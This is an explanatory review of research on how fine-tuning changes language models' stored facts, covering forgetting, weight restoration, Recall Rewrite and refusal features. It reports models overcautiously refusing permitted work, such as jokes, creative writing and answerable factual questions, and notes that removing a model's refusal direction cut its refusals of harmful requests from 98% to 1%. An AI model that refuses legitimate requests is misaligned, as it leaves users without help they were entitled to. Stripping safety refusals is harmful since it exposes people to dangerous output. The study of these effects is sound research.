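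The researchers also froze some of the weights. In one version they trained only the attention layers, and in another only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
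| Ordinary SFT without new facts | – | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, the model learned nearly all the new facts and kept most of the old ones. Training only the attention layers protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. That would suit a developer who wants to change a model's manner and not its knowledge. (An appendix states that training all the attention weights is not enough to prevent forgetting, which these figures contradict.)

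The feed-forward result shows that ordinary forgetting can occur while the attention weights stay fixed. Attention to names could still have weakened, because attention heads read the output of earlier feed-forward layers, but the weakening would then result from changes in those layers.

Penalties on the weights were much less effective than self-distillation, and left accuracy on old facts between 80% and 83%. Self-distillation's penalty on probabilities seems to work by preserving the model's ranking of likely answers. Applying it only to the saved copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position gave almost the full benefit, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave none.

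A simpler remedy is to remove unfamiliar facts from the training data, but removing too many can reduce accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones fell from about 16% to below 5%. It stayed at about 14% when the training data also included new facts. As with PaLM 2-S, training only on the most familiar facts made less familiar ones harder for the model to recall.

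### From short answers to long ones

All these tests forced the model to give one short answer. A chatbot writing several paragraphs can choose which facts to include. PaLM 2-S had to name a place when asked where Benedict is, but a chatbot asked to describe Benedict could leave out the county. It would also have many more chances to make a mistake. A long demonstration is also harder to grade, because it may mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't.

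In an experiment closer to ordinary chatbot training, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca and tested it on 229 short questions about facts the base model knew well. Accuracy started at 82%, rose to 87% after three passes through the data, and fell to 80% after five. With self-distillation it ended at 85%, a difference of only about 13 questions, and a judge model rated the answers about as highly as those from ordinary SFT. The results indicate that training on everyday instructions can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. They do not show how often it makes errors in long answers, since the test questions were short.

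More direct evidence comes from an experiment by Sheng-Chieh Lin and others, which Gekhman and colleagues describe. Lin's group fine-tuned a model on answers that a pretrained model had written either from memory or with the help of retrieved documents. The answers written with documents made the fine-tuned model less factual, presumably because the documents contained facts it did not know. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the PaLM 2-S effect and cites Lin's experiment as showing that the effect extends to long answers. It also cites work by Wu and others that found the effect for individual claims in instruction data.

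The effect probably has the same direction in chatbots, but there is little reason to expect the same size, because the loss of 8.3 points was measured on one model and one kind of question. It is also unclear how well early stopping would protect a chatbot. The best time to stop may differ between the many tasks in its training data, and InstructGPT's developers made 16 passes over their demonstrations because annotators preferred the results. In Dang's experiments, a single pass over unknown facts halved accuracy on the affected attribute.

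Some developers have therefore changed the fine-tuning data. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team matched its examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. When the examples are long answers written by people, developers can rewrite each one around the facts the model can recall, as in Recall Rewrite.

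## Llama: undoing most of the changes fine-tuning makes

The PaLM 2 experiment used the model's answers to measure the damage from unfamiliar facts. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for that damage in the weights in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They fine-tuned five of Meta's Llama base models, then restored some of one model's weights to their original values. Undoing the largest changes usually made that model's answers more accurate.

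### Training sets that differ in size and familiarity

The models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. The questions came from EntityQuestions, as in the PaLM 2 experiment. Training covered ten kinds of fact about places, such as birthplaces, capitals and headquarters.

To find out what each base model knew, the researchers turned every fact into 21 unfinished sentences, such as "Painblanc is located in", and had the model complete each one ten times. They sorted the facts into five groups by the share of the 210 completions that were correct. Each training set came from one group, and each model trained on its set once. The main score averages a model's accuracy on the five groups of test questions, so every group counts equally, whatever its size.

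Llama 3 8B did best after training on 240 examples. The paper's summary states that models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse. That figure is a drop of 13.69 percentage points, but it compares 240 facts the base model completed correctly 25 to 50% of the time with 1,920 facts it never completed correctly. When both sets consisted of facts it never completed correctly, the drop was 8.86 points.

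Training on the larger set also takes eight times as many steps, but longer training cannot be the only cause of the drop, because the results depended heavily on which facts the model was trained on. The table shows Llama 3 8B after 1,920 examples.

| How often the base model got the training facts right | Average over all five groups | Accuracy on the best-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.5% | 83.5% |
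| Up to 25% of the time | 52.7% | 84.2% |
| 25–50% | 57.5% | 90.7% |
| 50–75% | 55.2% | 91.7% |
| Over 75% | 53.9% | 93.2% |

As with PaLM 2, facts that the model half knew made the best training material.

### Comparing the probabilities of answers

The researchers first examined how much fine-tuning had changed the model's predictions. They used only test facts from the best-known group, because the base model completed those correctly however the sentence was worded. For each fact, they compared the base and fine-tuned models' predictions for the first token of the answer.

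A direct comparison would mostly pick up a change of format. The base model often gives a high probability to words such as "the", and fine-tuning teaches it to go straight to the answer. The researchers therefore took the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model scored highest, looked up the base model's scores for the same ten, and converted each set of ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the kind of measure that Kaplan and colleagues used as a penalty in self-distillation:

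$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the fine-tuned model's probability for token $i$, and $p'_i$ is the base model's. Suppose only two tokens matter, and the base model gives "France" 0.9 and "Belgium" 0.1. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. "France" is still the model's answer, but by a much smaller margin.

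The divergence fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then rose again. It rose most for the two least familiar groups of training facts, and accuracy on the best-known facts fell along with it. This is a correlation, and the measure misses some changes, such as when fine-tuning pushes the correct answer out of the top ten.

### Restoring the original weights

To test whether the changes in the weights caused the harm, Ye and colleagues undid some of them. For each weight in Llama 3 8B, they calculated the relative change

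$$r_i = \frac{|s_i - p_i|}{|p_i|}$$

where $p_i$ now stands for the weight's value before fine-tuning and $s_i$ for its value afterwards. They ranked the weights by $r_i$ and set those at the top of the ranking back to their old values, without any further training. The table gives the average score on the test questions for the models trained on 1,920 examples. (The first row differs slightly from the averages above, apparently because it comes from single models.)

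| Weights restored | Never correct | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| 5% | 49.9 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 57.3 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 58.3 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 22.1 | 60.0 | 6.9 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Restoring a fifth of the weights improved all five models, by 1.2 to 9.9 points. The gains were smaller for the five models trained on 240 examples. Restoring a tenth of the weights helped all of these models, but restoring a fifth lowered one model's score by more than seven points. On fourteen kinds of fact that the training had not covered, restoring a fifth helped four of the five models trained on 1,920 examples and slightly harmed the other.

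According to the paper's summary, up to 90% of the updates "do not contribute to knowledge enhancement". The 90% is a share of the total relative change, about 92% of which was in the most-changed fifth of the weights, so it does not mean that developers can reset 90% of the weights. Relative change also emphasizes weights that started near zero. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0011 has a relative change of 10, while one that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 has a relative change of 0.2, although it moved a hundred times as far. The changes that the researchers could safely undo may therefore make up much less than 90% of the total distance that the weights moved.

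Before any weights were restored, the model trained on never-correct facts answered 16.6% of its own training questions correctly. With a fifth of its weights restored, it still answered 15.2%, while its test score rose by almost ten points. This suggests that most of the damage to old facts came from changes that were not needed to store the new ones. The other four models became more accurate on their training questions after restoration.

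The collapse at 60% probably has more to do with format than with knowledge. Restoring all the weights would give back the base model, which could complete many of these facts when given unfinished sentences. But the test used the question format from the fine-tuning. The model seems to have learned to answer in that format through small relative changes to a large share of the weights, and it needs those changes even though they make up only a few percent of the total relative change.

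The best of several restored models scored 62.2, against 58.7 for ordinary SFT on a random mixture of facts. Picking the best version favours the restoration method, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen weights would show whether the most-changed weights are especially harmful or whether any partial return to the base model helps.

### Where the changes sit

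The top-ranked weights were spread over all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. About four fifths of them were in the feed-forward parts, which hold most of the model's weights anyway. Ye and colleagues restored the layers in blocks of four to find out which layers' changes the model needed. Judging by the scores, they used the models trained on 240 examples. Restoring any block from layer 8 to layer 27 changed accuracy by less than a point. Restoring the first four layers cut the scores of four of the five models to between 3% and 22%, and restoring the last four lowered the scores of three models by 7 to 25 points.

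Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used a different measurement and found the largest changes at the end of the network. They compared base models (OLMo 2 in four sizes, and Mistral 7B) with versions that had been through SFT but no preference training. For each layer, they checked whether inputs with similar activations in the base model still had similar activations to each other after SFT. In the largest OLMo 2 model, this similarity stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When they did their own fine-tuning, the attention weights also changed most in the late layers.

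The two results are compatible, because a layer can change little and still be necessary. Zhao and colleagues found that the best layers to train were in the middle of the network rather than near the end. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, and added these weights to one part of the network at a time. On school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-weight OLMo scored 37.5% with training in the upper-middle fifth of its layers and 28% with training in all of them. For the 13- and 32-billion-weight models, the best choice of middle layers gained only about three points. Training only the top fifth of the smallest model lowered its score from 19% to 13.5%.

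The division between attention and feed-forward layers may matter more for facts than depth does. Kaplan and colleagues also tried training only the attention layers in their experiment with Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Alpaca. Accuracy on facts ended 6.5 points higher than with ordinary SFT, and this small model still gained more than two thirds of the improvement in following instructions. A judge model preferred the base model's answers to a reference in 38.8% of cases, compared with 47.2% after attention-only training and 50.5% after ordinary SFT.

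Fine-tuning changes the output layer more in some models than in others. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found that layer almost identical in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, but substantially reorganised in those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Retraining only the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did with Llama 2, would therefore imitate some developers' training better than others'. Much of what a model uses to recognise a task also exists before fine-tuning. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looked for attention heads that help represent the task a prompt sets. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, these heads were largely the same before and after tuning, although the tuned models had more of them for most tasks.

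The changes also extend beyond the subject of the training data. After training Gemma 3 1B on mathematics, Chopra examined 20 of the most disrupted features in layer 22, and a quarter of them concerned computer code. He also reports that safety training disrupted three times as many features in layer 7 as in layer 22, a pattern he did not find with his other tasks. That ratio is weak evidence because he examined ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the number of disrupted features depends on how many such directions he found.

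### Whether facts stay in the same place

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, asked directly whether post-training moves stored facts. They compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with versions that had been through SFT alone and with the finished assistants. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Give the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", ask whether it is true or false, and save the activations at every layer and token.
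2. Do the same with a false statement that differs only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, but replace the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones from the true statement.

If the replacement moves the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that position carries information the model uses to judge the statement. Repeating the third step for every position produces a map. The maps for the base and tuned Llama models were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.979 and 0.998 over seven sets of statements, one of which came from facts in the SFT data.

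The researchers also moved activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but the reverse often failed. Evidently the tuned model could still use the old representations of facts, but fine-tuning had added something to its own representations that the base model could not use.

Fine-tuning also largely preserved the direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. A simple classifier built from the base model's activations recognised true statements in the tuned Llama models about as well as one built from their own. The direction linked to safety refusals changed much more. Removing the finished assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction only cut them to 95%.

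These maps are good evidence that tuned models process simple facts along much the same route as before, but weaker evidence about how the models store those facts. The method replaces activations, so it shows where information passes while the model reads a statement, not which weights hold the fact. The researchers also set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides small differences. And since each map averages over many statements, it could stay the same even if the model lost some individual facts.

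### Facts that are hidden and facts that are gone

A model can be unable to recall a fact it still stores. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a model on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, until it could recall them all. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose biographies overlapped with those of group B but not group A. Recall of group A collapsed early, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and later slowly declined. Nothing in the fine-tuning data could have retaught the model the facts about group A, so it must have kept them through the collapse.

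The researchers explain the collapse with a simplified memory, much like the one Kaplan's group used. Each person has a key that combines a part common to everyone with a part of their own. Training on the new people changes the internal state $h_a$ of an old fact $a$ at a rate of approximately

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the keys have in common, and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all of them move together.

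Suppose the people in group A live in European cities and the new people all live in Asian ones. For one person in group A, the model gives Lyon, the correct answer, a score of 6, Lille 4 and Osaka 3. If training adds 5 to every Asian city's score, the model wrongly answers Osaka, which now has 8, but Lyon still scores 2 points higher than Lille. Removing the common shift makes Lyon the answer again. In the simplified memory, the right answer for most facts in group A still scored highest among the group's typical answers, even at the lowest point.

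Recovery depends on normalisation, a step in the network that fixes the length of each internal state. Because the length is fixed, the part that identifies the individual shrinks as the common shift grows. This does no harm while the model is still wrong about the new people, but once it has learned their individual answers, the shift interferes with them and training reverses it. Changes specific to single facts keep building up and cause the later, lasting decline. When the new biographies overlapped with both groups, the model showed only this slow decline.

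Palit and colleagues also tested a pretrained language model and found that removing a single direction from each weight update brought back old facts. One direction per update could hardly contain all those facts, so most of them must have survived elsewhere in the weights. The evidence from Llama is less clear because Ye and colleagues put back original values, which may have held some of the lost information. The recovery therefore does not prove that the fine-tuned weights still contained it.

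Other evidence leaves open how much of the loss is permanent. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked 43 pairs of biological terms and identifiers that a model got right before fine-tuning. The model got 24 of them wrong at some point during training, and was far more likely to do so with pairs left out of the training data. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) interprets forgetting as lost access, because its model still gave a high probability to one statement of each forgotten fact. But the paper acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that it did not show the answers could be recovered.

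Du's maps therefore do not establish that post-training leaves knowledge unchanged. When a user asks where someone lives, the model gives the same wrong answer whether it has lost the correct city or only ranks another one above it. The difference matters to a developer, who may be able to recover a hidden fact by changing the weights slightly but has to teach the model an erased one again.

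## Recall Rewrite: fitting human answers to what the model can recall

In the PaLM 2 experiment, each training example contained a single fact, so the researchers could keep or drop the whole example. Answers written for a chatbot are harder to sort, because one answer may make twenty claims and the model may not know two of them. Recall Rewrite, a method from *Stick to What You Know*, removes the unfamiliar claims from each answer and keeps the rest for SFT.

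### Answers from volunteers who looked things up

The answers came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations for training chatbots. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, replied to them as the assistant, and ranked one another's replies (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). Under the project's guidelines, volunteers were to present only information verified by credible sources, warn the user about anything unverified, and not dodge questions. They were to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below correct replies but above incorrect ones.

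Annotators often did outside research before replying. This made their answers accurate, but SFT trains the model to give the same answers without the research. Annotators who could look things up presumably had little reason to write "I don't know", so the model would see few examples of declining to answer. The website also showed a progress bar that encouraged longer messages, although the guidelines asked for concise ones. Longer answers have more room for facts that the model lacks.

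### Testing each claim

The researchers took the opening exchange of each English conversation, which gave them 3,468 prompts with answers. Their main base model was Qwen 3 4B, from Alibaba. A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, did the editing:

1. GPT-5 mini splits an answer into claims. These include knowledge that the answer relies on without stating it, such as the number of lines in a haiku. Claims that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions, always stay.
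2. For every other claim, it writes five questions meant to test the fact without giving it away.
3. The base model answers each question twice, with some randomness.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each of the ten answers confirms the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. It then rewrites the annotator's answer without the claims that failed, changing as little as possible. If too little remains, it substitutes "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

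A claim passes if at least two of its five questions get a confirming answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. Requiring two confirmations guards against a question that gives away its own answer, and tolerating two contradictions allows for vague questions.

One prompt was "what is dark matter". The annotator replied that it is a hypothetical form of matter that does not interact with the electromagnetic field and probably makes up about 85% of the matter in the known universe. When asked for this share, Qwen answered 27% all ten times. That is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, so the annotator was right and the model had confused two figures. The claim failed, and GPT-5 mini deleted the sentence with the percentage. The seven other factual claims passed easily, so the rest of the answer stayed the same.

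Training on the shortened answer does not correct the 27%. It only avoids showing the model an example of stating a figure that it cannot recall.

Another annotator had correctly identified a lyric from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but Qwen attributed it to U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times. Removing the song's title left nothing useful in the annotator's answer, so the demonstration became a refusal.

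The 3,467 answers that the software could process contained 64,301 claims, and 62% of these needed factual knowledge. Qwen failed to recall about a fifth of the factual claims. After rewriting, 302 answers had become refusals, and more than a third of the others had lost no claims. The procedure cost about $44 in GPT-5 mini fees.

Some claims failed although the model seemed to know them. One annotator had written that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of Qwen's ten answers gave that year, but every question also asked for the city, and three answers named the wrong one. The limit was two contradictions, so the date was removed. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed. About 19% of the removed claims had no contradicting answers but too few confirming ones.

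### Results for Qwen 3 4B

The researchers compared Recall Rewrite with ordinary SFT on the annotators' original answers and with three other ways of fitting the training data to the model:

- FLAME, from Sheng-Chieh Lin's group, replaces the human answer with one from the base model whenever the prompt calls for facts.
- UNIT, from Wu's group, removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability.
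- Evidence Rewrite, which is new in the paper, also has the base model write the answer, but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.

Each fine-tuned model then wrote biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages and described the 500 subjects in WildHalu, a test that covers fields such as computing, finance and geography. About half of the WildHalu subjects have no Wikipedia page. Other models split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia or Google results. The percentages below exclude refusals and claims that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted.

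| Training data | WildHalu claims supported | Biography claims supported | Supported claims in all biographies | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

FLAME's failure suggests that a base model's writing is a poor guide to what it knows, because that writing includes things the model made up. Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims on both tests, but it declined half of the biographies and gave about half as many supported facts about people. Judging by the percentages, some 7,000 false claims disappeared along with those 2,500 supported facts.

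### How refusals raise the score

The paper also reports FActScore, which averages the share of supported claims over all prompts and counts a refusal as fully supported. If a model declines $r$ of $n$ prompts, and on average a share $s$ of its claims in the other answers is supported, the score is

$$\frac{r + (n - r)\,s}{n}$$

Recall Rewrite scored 76.4% on biographies, against 34.1% for ordinary SFT. However, the model refused 252 of the 500 prompts, and because each refusal counts as 100%, refusals contributed 50.4 of the 76.4 points. A model that refused every prompt would score 100%. On the prompts it did answer, the average score $s$ was only about 52%. The researchers warn that the higher score reflects a more cautious model rather than better answers to the same number of prompts.

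The share of supported claims excludes refusals, so a model can raise its average by declining to write about obscure people. A fairer comparison uses the 248 people whom both models described. For these people, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, and Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims rose from about 49% to 56%, a gain of 8 points, compared with 20 in the table.

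The lead over UNIT also depends on refusals. When the researchers cut the number of refusals in the training data from 302 to 100, Recall Rewrite declined to write 66 biographies, and 43.9% of its claims about people were supported, slightly less than with UNIT. On WildHalu, 82.8% of its claims were supported, still slightly more than with UNIT.

Most of the refusals were justified, however. For 224 of the 252 people Recall Rewrite refused to describe, less than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. The ordinary model described one of them, the Danish archer Maja Jager, as a Swedish singer who had won *The Voice* and competed in Eurovision.

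Recall Rewrite sometimes also brought out knowledge that ordinary SFT had left unused. The model trained with ordinary SFT described Monocle3, a software tool for analysing gene activity in single cells, as a brain implant for Parkinson's disease. The model trained with Recall Rewrite described it correctly. The base model must already have held much of this information, because both models started from it and removing claims from the training data could hardly have taught one of them about Monocle3.

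### Mixing known and unknown claims

Recall Rewrite changes several things at once, including answer length. To isolate the effect of familiarity, the researchers trained three models on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only which factual claims the answers kept.

| Known share of factual claims | WildHalu claims supported | Biography claims supported | Supported claims in all biographies | Biographies declined |
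|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Nearly all the improvement comes between 50% and 100% known claims, whereas the linear formula for PaLM 2 predicts two equal steps. Three mixtures are too few to show whether accuracy improves steadily as the last half of the unknown claims disappears or only once hardly any are left. The answers also averaged 16.5 claims in the all-known set and 12.6 in the all-unknown set, because unknown claims are rarer, and this difference in length could also have affected the results.

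The last column shows that refusals in the training data are not enough to teach a model to decline. All three models were trained on the same 302 refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge often declined to write biographies. Its training data generally contained an answer when the model could recall the facts and a refusal when it could not. The other two models' training answers also included facts they could not recall, so a lack of knowledge was probably not a reliable cue for declining.

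### False refusals

The rewriting also produced refusals that had nothing to do with missing knowledge. In 7 of the 302 cases, GPT-5 mini had removed no claims. In one of these, the user said they had eaten no food that day and that all pizzas are food, then asked whether they had eaten any pizza. The annotator had correctly answered no, but GPT-5 mini replaced this with a refusal. In 114 cases it had removed at most a quarter of the factual claims, and more than half of those answers contained code.

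The trained model also learned to refuse some requests. On IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, it declined 30, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. One asked for a joke about a man who works at the US tax agency. The training data included a refusal to "Tell me a funny joke!", which may explain these refusals. On the prompts it answered, the model followed instructions as well as the ordinary model.

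It also declined factual questions that it could have answered. On WildHalu, it refused to describe Lovenox, an anti-clotting drug, although all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were correct.

UnknownBench measures this problem by mixing ordinary questions with unanswerable ones. In one part, RefuNQ, the unanswerable questions have invented words in place of nouns. Recall Rewrite declined 79.1% of these, compared with 50.7% for ordinary SFT. But only 62.6% of its refusals were to unanswerable questions, compared with 67.7% for ordinary SFT. Since the test had equal numbers of both kinds, Recall Rewrite must have declined about 47% of the answerable questions, up from about 24%. Overall, it chose correctly between answering and declining 65.9% of the time, slightly above the 63.3% for ordinary SFT.

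### What later training adds in Olmo 3

Chatbots can also learn to decline to answer through the usual later stages of training. The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage and compared it with a version they had trained from the same base model using Recall Rewrite.

| Olmo 3 version | WildHalu claims supported | Biography claims supported | Supported claims in all biographies | Biographies declined |
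|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 77.9% | 30.7% | 4,638 | 9 |
| After DPO | 76.6% | 45.7% | 5,230 | 200 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 51.8% | 4,860 | 229 |
| Recall Rewrite | 82.7% | 47.3% | 3,730 | 120 |

Most of the refusals appeared with DPO. The model described 191 fewer people but made more supported claims in total, so the average number of supported claims per biography rose from about 9 to 17. DPO would have directly trained the model to refuse if refusals were more common among the preferred answers in Olmo's training pairs than among the rejected ones, but the study did not examine the pairs. Reinforcement learning added a few more refusals and raised the share of supported claims on both tests.

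Although Recall Rewrite used only SFT on a small dataset, it did better than the finished Olmo on WildHalu, but it did worse on biographies. The researchers did not test whether its benefits would persist after DPO and reinforcement learning.

Alibaba's own finished version of Qwen 3 4B declined to write 243 biographies, almost as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but the biographies it did write contained 6,100 supported claims, more than twice as many as Recall Rewrite's. A model can therefore decline often and still write informative answers about the people it can recall. Alibaba has not released the SFT data or the intermediate versions, so outsiders cannot tell which training stage produced this behavior.

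### How a model comes to decline

To decline at the right moment, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a sign in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked a base model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

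They then used sparse autoencoders, which Chopra also used to compare models before and after SFT, to find features that were active almost only for one group. One feature responded to names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another to invented ones, such as a player called Wilson Brown and a film called *20 Angry Men*.

To find out whether these features affect refusals, the researchers changed the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B:

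$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at the end of the name or the question, $d$ is the feature's direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost every question. The model declined far less often when the researchers altered its weights so it could no longer use this direction. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown.

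The researchers fitted the autoencoders to the base model, yet the directions they found controlled refusals in the chat model. The base model could evidently already tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and fine-tuning seems to have linked this ability to refusing. That could explain how 302 refusals were enough to make Qwen decline half the biographies.

The unknown-name direction also reduced how much later parts of the network attended to the name. Dang's group found a similar loss of attention after training a model on unfamiliar facts, but their model answered wrongly instead of declining. A model may therefore stop retrieving facts about a name without learning to say that it doesn't know them.

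These results warrant caution because the added directions were about twice as large as the activations themselves, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its chatbot Claude declines to answer by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, its researchers found that features representing an inability to answer were active whenever a user asked a question. Other features, for familiar names and known answers, suppressed them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude answered "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, it apologised and said it could not answer. The researchers then strengthened the known-answer features, and Claude named a sport, apparently at random.

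But a model can recognise a name without being able to recall the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, Claude declined to answer. These experiments needed unusually strong changes, and activating the features for unknown names did not make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan.

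Something similar may have happened when the Recall Rewrite model described Glaceon. It correctly called Glaceon a Pokémon, then invented wings and a triangular tail. It made fifteen false claims, while the ordinary model made four.

### Tests that reward guessing

A model may have an internal sign that it doesn't know an answer and still guess, if guessing earns a better score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations persist for this reason. In their account, a pretrained model makes false statements because it cannot distinguish some of them from facts. Later training and testing sustain the problem because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

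Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $a$ for "I don't know". A model that has a probability $p$ of guessing correctly earns $p$ points on average by answering, so it does better to answer whenever

$$p > a$$

On a test that counts only correct answers, $a$ is 0, and even a guess with a 5% chance of success is worth making. FActScore has the opposite fault, because it gives a refusal 1 point, the most any answer can earn, so declining never lowers the score. With $a$ at 0.5, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. OpenAssistant's ranking rule also puts an admission of ignorance between a right answer and a wrong one, but a ranking does not determine how far the admission should be from each.

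Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the tests that already dominate public rankings. They think adding more hallucination tests would not be enough, because guessing would still raise models' scores on all the others.

*Stick to What You Know* controls refusals through the demonstrations. Developers can also use reinforcement learning with an explicit reward for "I don't know", which *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Part of the evidence comes from mathematics problems, where a model must judge whether it can work out the answer, so the best reward may differ for questions that depend on recalling a fact.

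## Base and tuned siblings: whether the model believes the prompt or its memory

The Recall Rewrite experiments tested what a model could say from memory. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) examined how tuning affects knowledge conflicts, in which the prompt contradicts that memory. They compared three small base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B) with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. "Instruction tuning" can mean SFT alone, but developers' finished versions have usually had preference training too.

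### A footballer who plays basketball

The researchers used false statements about athletes' sports, official languages, company headquarters and capital cities, with 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. Each falsehood had a short and a long form. The short form stated that Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball, then repeated the sentence without its last word. The long form was a passage describing Messi as a professional basketball player who had been drafted into the NBA. The model continued the text, and the researchers checked whether it gave the false answer or the true one.

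The table shows how often each model gave the false answer from the prompt.

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models accepted the bare sentence far less often than the base models did, although training a model to follow users might be expected to make it accept their statements more readily. Pandere and colleagues consider this sensible, since the sentence is false and comes without support. But rejecting it did not always lead to the right answer. The number of prompts on which Gemma gave neither answer rose from 0 to 48.

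Tuning made little difference when the passage was included. The researchers attribute this to the passage's coherence and apparent evidence, but the passage also repeated the wrong answer several times and ended with a question. Repetition may explain part of the effect, since *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that repeating a passage could make models rely on it as much as adding reasons did.

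The base models' high rates may also have little to do with belief. When a text states that Messi plays basketball and then starts the same sentence again, copying the ending is a natural continuation, whatever the model has stored about Messi. The tuned models received the same raw text, without the chat template (the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the assistant's). Their rates could therefore be lower partly because they are less likely to copy.

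Other comparisons mostly find that the prompt sways tuned models less than their base versions. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), statements in the prompt lowered the performance of three base models by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5%, and that of their tuned versions by 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5%. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that contradictory statements generally swayed base models at least as much as tuned ones. Qwen3 8B was an exception, as its tuned version agreed with the prompt 18.1% more often than its base version.

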